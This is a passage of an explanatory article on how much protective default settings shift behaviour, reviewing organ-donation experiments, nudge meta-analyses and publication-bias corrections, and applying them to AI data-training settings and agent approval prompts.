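# How much safe default settings in AI products change what users do

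## What a default is and what it can change

A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no choice. Pension plans, web forms and AI products all have them. A chatbot company decides whether to train on the conversations of new users who haven't changed their settings. A company that sells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files or sending email) decides which actions the agent may take without asking first. A safe default is the more protective option, such as not training on chats or requiring approval before the agent acts.

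Safe defaults appeal to companies and regulators because they cost little and forbid nothing, and because defaults have a reputation for changing behaviour a lot. Much of that reputation comes from research on organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up. This is an opt-in default, which means a person must act to join or to switch something on. A second group read that residents were donors unless they said otherwise. This is an opt-out default, which means a person must act to leave or to switch something off. People in either group could change their status with one click. Under opt-in 42% agreed to be donors, and under opt-out 82% did. A third group had to choose with neither answer filled in, a design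 with no default called active choice, and 79% agreed.

The choice was hypothetical, so nobody in the experiment joined a donor register, and later work gives some reason to worry about that. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the scenario, still hypothetical, in a preregistered study of 1,920 Americans. They found that 62.5% agreed to be donors under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% under active choice, so the default effect was 11 percentage points instead of 40. They also tried to repeat an older result on whether people agree to hear about future health surveys. The default made no difference overall (61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out), but the wording made a very large one, with 92% agreeing when the question read "notify me" and 29% when it read "do NOT notify me".

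The best evidence on real decisions comes from Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry, so people who registered during the experiment really became registered donors. Some participants saw a box they could tick to join, and others had to answer yes or no. Requiring an answer had raised agreement by 37 points over opt-in in the 2003 experiment, but it had no measurable effect among the 377 people who arrived unregistered in this one, and the estimate was slightly negative. By then, California and New York had already passed laws to adopt the yes/no question. Kessler and Roth did not test opt-out, because US law requires donors to make an affirmative statement, so their study provides no real-world check on the 82% figure.

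### Telling a default from its neighbours

Several other designs do a similar job to a default. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the user does nothing.

| Design | If the user does nothing | Example in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The preset option applies | A chatbot keeps conversations out of training until the user switches training on |
| Active choice | The user cannot go on | A sign-up page offers "allow training" and "do not allow training" with neither selected |
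| Warning | The action goes ahead | A line under the chat box tells users that answers may contain errors |
| Prompt | The action waits | An agent asks for approval before it deletes a file |
| Mandate | The rule applies, and the user cannot change it | An employer locks the agent's settings so that no employee can turn approval off |

A default is a kind of nudge, meaning a change in how options are presented that forbids none of them and does not much alter their price. A setting is a default rather than a mandate only if people can really opt out of it. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed the experimental literature and excluded studies in which the supposed default in effect banned some options.

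Approval prompts and defaults are easy to confuse because AI agents use both at once. In a prompt, the user approves or rejects a single action. A setting controls whether prompts appear, and that setting has a default. A user can therefore keep the safe default for a year and still approve everything the agent proposes.

The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" are ambiguous unless the writer says what the user is opting into or out of. A chatbot that doesn't train on a user's data unless the user turns that setting on is opt-in for training and opt-out for protection from training.

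Active choice produces results somewhere between those of a protective default and an unprotective one, but its exact position varies. In the organ donor scenario, its result was close to that of opt-out, probably because most Americans favour donation when they have to answer. Lemken looked at studies that tested all three designs, and their results tentatively suggest the reverse, with active choice usually closer to the default that the designer did not want. Requiring users to answer a question about training at sign-up would therefore not necessarily produce the same result as a safe default.

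### Setting, behaviour, outcome

A claim that a default "works" can mean that people leave the setting where it was, that they act differently, or that less harm occurs. Suppose a company sells a coding agent to 1,000 programmers, and by default the agent asks for approval before it runs any command. Six months later, 900 of them still have approval on. In the first week, the programmers read each request for several seconds and refused one in twenty. By the sixth month, they answer in under a second and refuse almost none, which is roughly what would happen with no approval step. The company counts nine serious accidents, such as a deleted database, compared with ten in the previous six months. Someone who saw only that 90% of users kept the safe default would think it had succeeded.

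Accidents can also fall for reasons unrelated to the approval setting. They might have fallen to two only because the company released a better model in March.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared real organ donation policies across European countries. They found that between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors in opt-in countries, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in opt-out countries. After controlling for factors such as transplant infrastructure and religion, they found that opt-out was associated with an increase in actual donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. This gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the gap in consent, because families object and hospitals differ in what they can do. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of this evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospital systems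 that recover organs.

England switched to opt-out in May 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4% of the population had recorded a refusal by January 2026. Yet the share of families who agreed to donation when nurses approached them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and there were 1,207 deceased donors in 2025, compared with 1,432 in 2019. An official evaluation concluded that the new law probably did not cause the fall. The pandemic arrived at the same time, and public opinion of the health service has dropped sharply since. But the English figures do show that a 4% opt-out rate is very weak evidence of consent, because in recent years more than half of families said no when the dead person had never registered a decision.

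The Netherlands changed its law in the same summer but asked every adult for a decision, and recorded "no objection" only for those who did not reply. There, 31% have registered a refusal. The two countries differ in other ways too, but it seems likely that many of the people in England who have not registered a decision have stayed silent for some reason other than being willing to donate.

Defaults can also have unintended effects on behaviour. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compares six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. The number of living donors fell by a statistically significant 29%, while the 7% rise in deceased donors was not significant. Follow-up surveys and experiments suggest one reason is that people believe more strongly under opt-out that the supply of organs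 is already sufficient. The evidence is limited, because only six countries switched and three of them did so during the pandemic. But a similar effect is plausible in software, where someone who believes that a safe setting has dealt with the risk may drop other precautions.

### Why defaults move people

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults affect choices. The first is effort. Changing a default can mean finding a menu or filling in a form, and it also means working out what one wants, which is often harder. The second is implied endorsement, meaning that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. In a 2006 experiment, participants inferred that policymakers who made donation the default thought people ought to donate. The third is that people treat the default as something they already own, so switching looks like an exchange, and people tend to feel losses more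 keenly than gains.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to measure all three at once. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their renovated home and would swap them for another type with no labour charge. The inefficient bulbs cost $9 for the set and the efficient ones $54. When the inefficient bulbs were already in place, 44% of people kept them. When the efficient bulbs were in place, 20% switched to the inefficient ones.

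The thoughts people wrote down predicted who stayed with the default, but the time they took and their agreement that the contractor seemed to want a certain answer did not. People listed more arguments for the installed bulb, and listed them earlier. In a third experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled which bulb's case participants wrote down first. The default shifted choices by 39 points when they started with the installed bulb and by 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they started with the alternative.

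This is good evidence that ownership matters in that scenario, but weak evidence that effort doesn't matter elsewhere, because the bulbs were imaginary and the contractor was going to do all the work. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested the three causes more broadly. Two coders rated 58 sets of results for how strongly each design drew on each cause. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested endorsement or ownership, and ease made no detectable difference. But Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that few of the original experiments had varied how hard it was to leave the default, so this is also weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

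How much people care about the choice also matters. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a plain-language account of that analysis, gives the example of search engines, where most people have no strong preference and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default.

If people keep a default because changing it takes effort, designers should expect its effect to shrink when it becomes easier to change. If people keep it because they take it as a recommendation, its effect depends on trust, and there is some evidence that defaults lose force when people distrust whoever chose them. This dependence on trust could weaken a default that plainly serves the company, such as one that allows training on users' data, but it could help a safe default, which users may read as a warning from people who know the product.

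### Reading an effect size

Studies of defaults measure different things, such as dollars saved or the share of people who agree, so researchers convert the results to a common scale, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A d of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

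For a yes/no choice, d needs translating. One standard method goes through odds, meaning the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. It assumes that behind each answer lies a leaning that varies smoothly across people, in a bell-like curve called the logistic distribution, and that a person says yes when the leaning passes some threshold. The standard deviation of that curve is π/√3, about 1.81, on the scale of the logarithm of the odds. Shifting everyone by d standard deviations therefore multiplies the odds by

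odds ratio = exp(d × π/√3)

The same effect size can change choices by different amounts, depending on how many people would choose the option under opt-in. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.68 in published studies, which corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0.68 × 1.81), or about 3.43. If half of people would choose an option under opt-in, the odds are 1. Making it the default raises the odds to 3.43 and the share to 3.43/4.43, or 77%, an increase of 27 points. If only 5% would choose it under opt-in, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.18 and the share to about 15%, an increase of 10 points.

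The choice of conversion formula matters most when the starting rate is low. Jachimowicz and colleagues converted yes/no results to d with a different formula, the arcsine transformation, and reversing it turns a starting rate of 5% into about 29%. With either formula, forecasting a product's results from d requires knowing what users would do under the opposite default. The logistic formula can also convert the odds ratios from the two organ donor experiments to d. The original experiment's odds ratio of 5.93 becomes a d of about 0.98, and the 2023 repeat's 1.67 becomes about 0.28.

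No d in that range could produce the national figures of 12% consent in Germany under opt-in and more than 99.9% in Austria under opt-out. Everyone in the experiments was asked the question, whereas most Austrians presumably never answered it. Most settings pages are closer to the Austrian case, because users can keep the default without ever seeing the question.

### Three safeguards in AI products

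Data settings determine how long a company keeps a user's conversations and whether it may train models on them. Permission settings control what an agent may do without asking. The strictest requires approval for each action. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks them instead. In bypass mode, the agent acts with no approval step. Under human review, a person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect, as when a clerk must confirm a recommended decision before it goes out.

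A data setting is chosen once, so if the safe option is the default, users are protected without doing anything, and inertia helps keep the setting in place. With permission prompts, the safe default takes effort every time. Users can avoid this by switching prompts off or by approving them without reading, and settings data will not show the latter. Human review similarly requires attention to each case. Results from organ registers and pension plans, where one decision or none settles the matter for years, look like a reasonable first guide to data settings, but they are a much poorer guide to permission prompts and human review.

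## The average effect in published studies of defaults

People who say that defaults have large effects often cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies and found an average effect of d = 0.68. The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. But the effects of individual defaults varied a great deal, and that variation matters more than the average to anyone trying to predict what one particular setting will do.

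### The studies behind the average

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched five databases and the abstracts of four conferences, and asked for papers on two academic mailing lists, finishing in May 2017. They kept only studies that compared opt-in directly with opt-out, which excluded comparisons of opt-out with active choice, and dropped studies that gave too little data to calculate d. This left 58 results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants.

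More than half of those participants (41,952) came from one trial with customers of a German energy supplier. That trial does not dominate the average, because Jachimowicz and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study measures its own true effect and estimates the average of those effects. When the true effects vary as much as they do here, the model gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones. The smallest study, with 51 people, gets roughly four-fifths of the weight of the German trial. The average therefore depends heavily on small studies, which are the most vulnerable to selective publication.

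Some articles contributed several results, and results from the same team tend to resemble each other. When Jachimowicz and colleagues allowed for this, the average fell slightly, to 0.63.

Across the 38 results that concerned yes/no choices, opt-out raised the share of people choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points. Columbia Business School's summary of the work misreports this as "27 percent more often". If 40% of people would choose an option under opt-in, a rise of 27 percentage points brings the share to 67%, while a rise of 27 percent brings it only to about 51%.

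### What a new study should expect

Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning fewer people chose the option when it was the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites an experiment with a negative effect, in which 75% of parents consented to vaccinating their sons against human papillomavirus when no vaccination was the default, and 52% consented when vaccination was the default.

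Researchers often describe this kind of variation with I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated an I² of 98%. But I² depends on how large the studies are as well as on how much their true effects differ. If every study had a million participants, sampling error would almost vanish, and I² would be close to 100% even if the true effects were nearly the same. When Jachimowicz and colleagues left out the studies with more than 1,000 people, I² fell to 93%.

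A prediction interval is more useful, because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar default would probably fall. It needs the variance of the true effects between studies, written τ². An approximate value follows from the published figures. The confidence interval extends 0.15 on either side of the average, which implies a standard error (SE) of about 0.077. With 58 studies of nearly equal weight, the total variance is about 58 × 0.077², or 0.34. If 98% of that is real variation, τ² is about 0.33 and τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 0.58. The 95% prediction interval is then

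d ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.68 ± 1.16

or from about −0.5 to 1.8. This fits the spread of the individual results, which White and colleagues put at −0.5 to 2.

This interval is wide. If half of users would choose an option under opt-in, the logistic conversion implies that making it the default could leave the share anywhere between 29% and 96%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one default in eight does nothing or backfires, and about one in five has an effect below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. The average is still informative, because most defaults do move people in the intended direction, but Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) calls a headline figure of this kind "at best the center of a heterogeneous distribution".

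Later results are similar. *The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers 92 studies with 112,212 participants, found by searching Chinese and English databases up to the end of 2020. The average effect was 0.59, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.71 and an I² of 98%. The same calculation gives a prediction interval of about −0.6 to 1.8. These studies overlap with the earlier set, so this is only partly an independent check. In medicine, *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis of nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their treatment, also has an I² of 98%. Its average odds ratio was 4.17, but the prediction interval was 0.37 to 46.74, so the next such nudge could plausibly cut the odds of a conversation by more than half or multiply them more than fortyfold.

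Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that about 30% of the variation in effects was between articles and 64% was between studies in the same article. So researchers who ran several experiments for one article often got quite different effects. A company that has tested one default in its product should therefore be cautious about assuming that the next will have a similar effect.

### Where the effect was larger

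To explain the variation, Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for moderators, meaning study features associated with larger or smaller effects. They coded the subject of each choice, whether the study took place in the field or the laboratory, whether it was online, whether it was in the United States, whether money was at stake and several other features.

The subject of the decision mattered most. Defaults had effects about 0.73 standard deviations larger in decisions about buying a product or service than in other decisions. Effects seemed to be smaller in environmental decisions, but that result was statistically significant in only some models. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold their environmental preferences more strongly than their consumer preferences. Zhao and colleagues similarly found the largest effects in decisions about money. They also found effects about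 0.44 larger in Western countries than in Eastern ones, though they had few Eastern studies.

An AI product's settings don't fit clearly into this scheme. Choosing whether a chatbot may train on a conversation is not really a purchase, and it is certainly not a health or environmental decision. The 2019 set includes the older experiment on whether people agree to hear about future health surveys, which is fairly close to a data setting, but Chandrashekar and colleagues failed to repeat that result in 2023.

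A graduate student and a research assistant, neither of them an author, rated the 2019 set for effort, implied endorsement and ownership. They had to judge from each study's design because few of the original experiments had measured any of these three causes. They scored effort and endorsement from 0 to 2 and marked ownership as present or absent. Their agreement was good on ownership (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderate on endorsement (0.59) and effort (0.58).

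Each step up the endorsement scale was associated with an effect 0.32 larger, and ownership with an effect 0.31 larger. Both results were barely significant, and the ownership result was no longer significant (p = 0.08) when Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method that allows for several results from the same study. The estimate for effort was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are also consistent with an increase of 0.2 per step. The full model had about 14 predictors for only 58 results, so these findings are best treated as suggestions for experiments that vary one cause at a time. Even with every predictor in the model, I² was 92%, so most of the remaining differences between studies were real and unexplained.

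Effects in field experiments did not differ significantly from those in laboratory experiments, either in this analysis or in that of Zhao and colleagues. Lemken takes the 2019 result to show that defaults work about as well in the field as in the lab. That may be right, but the studies vary so much that there could be a sizeable difference that did not reach significance. The existing field trials may also be unusually promising ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention an argument that researchers often run a small viability study first, and go ahead with a field trial only if the results look good.

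### When people have longer to decide

White and colleagues thought that time might account for some of the unexplained variation, because people in a hurry may be more likely to accept the default than people with time to think. In four experiments, they told participants they had earned an extra $0.10 and asked whether they would give it to a charity. The default was to donate for half of the participants and to keep the money for the other half.

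In the first experiment, 122 people took as long as they liked to decide whether to donate. Overall the default made no difference, with 50% donating when that was the default and 48% when it was not. But the default to donate raised donations among people who answered in under 1.6 seconds and lowered them among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds. Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so in the other three experiments White and colleagues gave some people two seconds and others no limit. They preregistered the last experiment and ran it with a nationally representative American sample.

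| Study by White and colleagues | Participants | Donated with two seconds: donation the default / not the default | Donated with no limit: donation the default / not the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (hypothetical donation) | 119 | 73% / 31% | 50% / 57% |
| Experiment 3 | 222 | 86% / 32% | 74% / 57% |
| Experiment 4 | 637 | 86% / about 30% | 66% / 64% |
| All their data, including pilot studies | 2,359 | 78% / 33% | 61% / 51% |

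When people had two seconds to choose, the default had a very large effect in every experiment. With no time limit, no single experiment showed a significant effect, and White and colleagues describe the advantage as "trivial or nonexistent". But in their pooled data, the default still added 10 percentage points without a time limit, a significant difference and close to the 11 points in the 2023 repeat of the organ donor scenario. The individual experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size, because detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 390 people per group, and even the largest experiment had only about 160 per group without a time limit.

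The two-second condition also put participants under time pressure, which most people who leave a software setting alone don't face. Some participants probably kept the preselected answer because they did not have time to read the page and click on the other answer. In experiment 4, the default had a smaller effect on people who knew about the time limit (46 points) than on people who didn't (65 points), perhaps because those who knew were ready to act.

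Even people with no time limit took only about six seconds on average in experiments 2 and 3. In Dinner and colleagues' light bulb experiment, by contrast, the quicker participants took about 20 seconds and the slower ones about a minute, and the default affected both groups' choices. White and colleagues argue that these decisions were all too slow to reveal an effect of time. They may be right, but a default effect that persists after a full minute of thought can't be due to haste. Defaults have also had large effects on retirement saving, where employees usually have weeks to decide.

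Time pressure probably strengthens defaults, and having plenty of time to decide does not necessarily remove their effect. For AI products, it therefore matters how users first encounter a setting. Someone who is asked whether their data can be used for training while hurrying through sign-up is closer to the two-second condition than someone who has gone looking for the privacy page.

### How the question is worded

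Designers choose the wording of a question as well as its default, and the wording can matter more. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) tested both at once with 1,072 Americans. Participants imagined choosing between a job that paid $600 a week with 20 days of paid holiday and one that paid $630 with 10 days. In the scenario, some already had one of the jobs, which made it the default, and others had neither. Half had to say which job they would choose, and the other half which they would reject.

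Averaged over the defaults, 69% of participants preferred the job with more holiday when asked which job they would choose, compared with 54% when asked which they would reject. The default had a weaker and less consistent effect. Among people asked to choose, the published odds imply that about 76% chose the job with more holiday when they had no current job, 70% when it was their current job and 61% when their current job was the better-paid one. The 9-point gap between the two defaults is modest, and people who already had the job with more holiday were no more likely to prefer it than people with no job.

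The participants then made a similar choice between two medicines, one cheaper and one taken less often. The wording again shifted preferences by about 16 points, and the default had no detectable effect. Chandrashekar and Fillon suggest that people may have paid closer attention to the question about their health.

Both choices were hypothetical, simple trade-offs on which most people leaned the same way. Confusion may also explain part of the wording effect. People rarely have to say which option they reject, and anyone who misread the question would have picked the opposite of what they meant, pulling the results towards 50%. Such confusion would matter more in a product than in a laboratory, because a user who misreads "do not use my chats for training" ends up with the wrong setting. Together with the 2023 "notify me" result, these findings suggest that a company should test a setting's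 wording as well as its default.

### Why the check for publication bias left the question open

Publication bias distorts the average effect because studies with positive or significant results are more likely to be published. If researchers run 100 studies of defaults and publish only the 60 with the largest effects, the average published effect will be too high.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, precise studies should cluster near the average at the top, and imprecise ones should spread evenly to both sides lower down. If small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, the lower left of the graph would look empty. They then used the trim-and-fill method, which adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical. It added eight, which raised the average to 0.80. They inferred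 that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, perhaps because researchers don't bother to report yet another strong default effect. They also ran Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies have systematically different effects, and found no sign that they do (p = 0.69).

These methods work best when all the studies measure roughly the same effect. Here the true effects probably range from below zero to well above 1, so many studies fall outside the funnel for reasons unrelated to publication. The eight "missing" studies may only reflect which topics researchers chose. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that Egger's test produces too many false positives when studies vary this much. But the test found no bias here, so the more relevant concern is that it missed a real one, since widely varying true effects can easily hide moderate asymmetry in the funnel.

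The methods also use only the shape of the funnel plot. They don't model how authors and editors treat significant results differently from non-significant ones, which causes the bias. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and significant, which could mean that defaults reliably have strong effects or that many weak results were never published.

Zhao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Trim-and-fill added 16 studies to their set and raised the average from 0.59 to 0.74, and Egger's test again found no sign of publication bias. They calculated that it would take 153,644 unpublished studies with null results to make their average non-significant. This is good evidence that the average effect of defaults is above zero, but it does very little to show whether it is 0.6 or 0.2. They also excluded dissertations and conference papers, which are among the places where a null result is most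 likely to appear.

Newer methods directly model how significant results are selected for publication, and they can give much lower averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied one of these methods to a large collection of nudges of all kinds and found no evidence of an overall effect after the adjustment.

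## Correcting for publication bias, and the dispute over nudges

The short paper by Maier and colleagues is part of a dispute that began in 2022 and is still going on. The dispute covers all kinds of nudges, including defaults, and much of it is about how reliable the corrections for publication bias are.

### How selection inflates an average

Suppose a nudge has a true effect of d = 0.20, and 100 teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. The standard error of each result is about √(2/50), or 0.20, so the results vary widely around the true effect. To be statistically significant, a positive result must be at least about 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.39. Any team that finds a significant positive effect therefore overestimates it by a factor of nearly two or more.

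About 17 of 100 teams will get a significant result by luck, and their results will average 0.50. The other 83 will average 0.14. If journals publish all 17 significant results and one in ten of the others, readers will see about 25 studies with an average of 0.38. That is nearly double the true effect, even though every team reported its data honestly.

The bias shrinks quickly as studies grow. With 800 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.05, about 98 of the 100 teams get a significant result, and the published average is 0.20 even if journals reject the rest. With small studies, even a nudge that did nothing would produce a few significant positive results, and those would average 0.47. A large average from small studies can therefore come from a wide range of true effects, including none.

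Many researchers don't submit non-significant or wrong-signed results because they expect a rejection, as *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) points out. Leaving out these results distorts the average estimate as much as if journals had rejected them.

### How the corrections work

A selection model estimates how much less likely a non-significant result is to appear in print, and gives extra weight to the ones that do appear. In the example, a model that correctly put the chance at one in ten would count each of the eight published non-significant studies ten times:

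(17 × 0.50 + 80 × 0.14) / 97 = 0.20

This recovers the true effect. But the model has to estimate the "one in ten" from the published studies alone. It assumes a shape for the distribution of effects, usually a bell curve, and treats a shortage of results just below the significance threshold, or below zero, as a sign that some studies are missing. If the true effects don't follow that shape, a real feature of the data can look like missing studies.

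Regression methods work because selection distorts small studies most. They plot each study's effect against its standard error, fit a line, and take its value at a standard error of zero as the predicted result of an infinitely large study. Suppose the literature in the example contains equal numbers of the small studies (standard error 0.20, published average 0.38) and the large ones (standard error 0.05, published average 0.20). The basic version, the precision-effect test (PET), fits a straight line through those points and gives 0.14, which is too low because the bias does not grow linearly with the standard error. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead and gives 0.19.

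Regression also assumes that small and large studies would find similar effects if no results were missing, which is doubtful for nudges. A team that approaches people face to face can't afford 10,000 participants, but its nudge may well be stronger than a letter sent to 10,000 households. The regression would count that difference as publication bias.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits a set of models, including selection models and regressions, instead of relying on one method. Some of the models assume that the average effect is zero, and some assume no publication bias. RoBMA then averages the models, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. Models that fix the effect at zero therefore pull the final estimate towards zero when they carry much weight. RoBMA also produces a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. By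 convention, a Bayes factor of 3 to 10 is moderate evidence and anything above 10 is strong, while a value near 1 means the data fit both hypotheses about equally well.

It is uncertain how well these corrections work in practice. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a check by Kvarven and colleagues on 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication by many laboratories. The meta-analyses overestimated the effects, as publication bias would predict. Correcting them with trim-and-fill, a selection model, or a combination of PET and PEESE did not bring them meaningfully closer to the replications. Kvarven and colleagues did not test RoBMA, though it uses models from the same families.

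### The nudge meta-analysis and its critics

The dispute centres on data from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis in the journal PNAS. The first version covered more than 450 effects, with an average of d = 0.45. Mertens and colleagues corrected their data within months, which left 447 effects from 212 publications and an average of 0.43. The argument since then has been about publication bias.

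Mertens and colleagues tested for publication bias and found it. They estimated that correcting for it would lower the average effect to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to about 0.08 if it was severe. They judged that the evidence only partly supported severe bias, and drew most of their conclusions from the uncorrected figures.

Maier and colleagues ran RoBMA on the corrected data. A model that accounted for several results coming from the same study was too demanding to compute, so they ran the analysis in two ways, either treating all the results as independent or keeping only the most precise result from each study. They also analysed each of Mertens and colleagues' three categories of nudge separately. "Information" nudges change what people are told, and "assistance" nudges include reminders and pledges. "Structure" nudges change how the options are arranged, and include defaults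 as well as other designs, such as changes to the effort that an option takes.

| Nudges | Uncorrected d | RoBMA, all results (95% interval) | RoBMA, most precise results only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
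| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

For information nudges, the data fit "no average effect" about 34 times better than "some average effect", and for assistance nudges about nine times better. For structure nudges, the category that includes defaults, the factor is 1.12, which is too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis. When only the most precise results are included, the data for structure nudges favour an average effect by about three to one. The evidence on structure nudges is therefore inconclusive, and it doesn't show that they have no effect.

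The logistic conversion turns these figures into percentage points:

| Estimate for structure nudges | Gain if 50% would choose the option anyway | Gain if 5% would |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (0.58) | 24 points | 8 points |
| RoBMA, all results (0.12) | 5 points (0 to 19) | 1 point (0 to 5) |
| RoBMA, most precise results (0.23) | 10 points (0 to 21) | 2 points (0 to 6) |

The estimate of 0.12 averages over models that assume no average effect and models that allow one. RoBMA by default gives the two possibilities even odds, so a Bayes factor of 1.12 puts the probability of no average effect at about 53%. The models that allow an effect then average roughly 0.12/0.47, or 0.25. The same calculation for the most precise results gives about 0.31. Someone who finds it implausible that structure nudges have an average effect of exactly zero should therefore expect an effect of roughly 0.25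 to 0.31, or 11 to 14 percentage points if half of people would choose the option anyway. That is about half of the uncorrected gain.

PNAS published two other critical letters. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three more corrections to the same database. The average effect was −0.01 with a selection model, 0.06 using only the adequately powered studies, and 0.08 with trim-and-fill. They concluded that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges "with a few exceptions (e.g., defaults)". They may be right about defaults, but their evidence was the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose average of 0.68 has not been corrected for the publication bias they had found in the rest of the literature.

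The other letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), reports that in four of the six subject areas the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero, while a long tail stretches out to very large positive effects. Bakdash and Marusich think the most likely reason is that unfavourable results were never published. They also found that 63% of all the effects lie below the overall average. Even if no study were missing, then, the average would overstate what the typical nudge does, because a few very large effects pull it up.

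Mertens and colleagues published a reply in which they disputed none of the substantive objections, according to Dung's *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025).

### The sceptical argument about defaults

These results could be used to argue that safe defaults have almost no effect. The argument is that the nudge literature is badly biased, that the average effect of nudges is near zero once that bias is corrected, and that defaults are nudges and share that average. The conclusion follows if every step holds, but the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others.

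### Is the nudge literature biased?

A direct way to check is to compare published studies with a complete record of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this using records from two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve public services. One works with federal agencies and the other with city governments. Both units had recorded every trial since 2015, whatever the result. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials, with 243 nudges and more than 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals, containing 74 nudges and about 505,000 people.

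The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journals, from a starting rate of 26%, and by 1.4 points in the nudge units, from 17%.

The journal trials were much smaller than the nudge unit trials, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006. For half of the journal nudges, the trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant result in each journal paper. It was just above the threshold for significance in nine papers and just below it in only two, whereas the nudge unit trials showed no such gap. They estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to appear in a journal as one with a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the journal average from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9.

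In the 2020 paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that publication bias could account for the whole difference between the two samples. In the final version, which *Econometrica* published in 2022, they lowered this to about 70% and attributed most of the remainder to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal trials more often involved in-person contact, while the nudge units mostly sent emails, letters and postcards.

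Some of the journal average comes from errors. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson on their methods blog Data Colada, examined the largest effects. The top three all came from one study, in which a researcher dressed as a supermarket employee told Swedish shoppers about organic bananas. The study had no randomly assigned control group and compared its results with the previous week's sales. Without that paper, the journal average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure and noted that it is still far above 1.4.

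Publication bias is well established in the nudge literature as a whole, but the evidence for it is weaker among default studies. Egger's test gives a coefficient of 2.10 for the nudge data, which Maier and colleagues classify as severe, but it found no sign of bias in the 2019 set of default studies. Trim-and-fill cut the average effect to 0.08 for nudges and raised it for defaults. Both tests could have missed a real bias among the default studies, but the results are some reason to think that selection has distorted those studies less.

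### Is the corrected average near zero?

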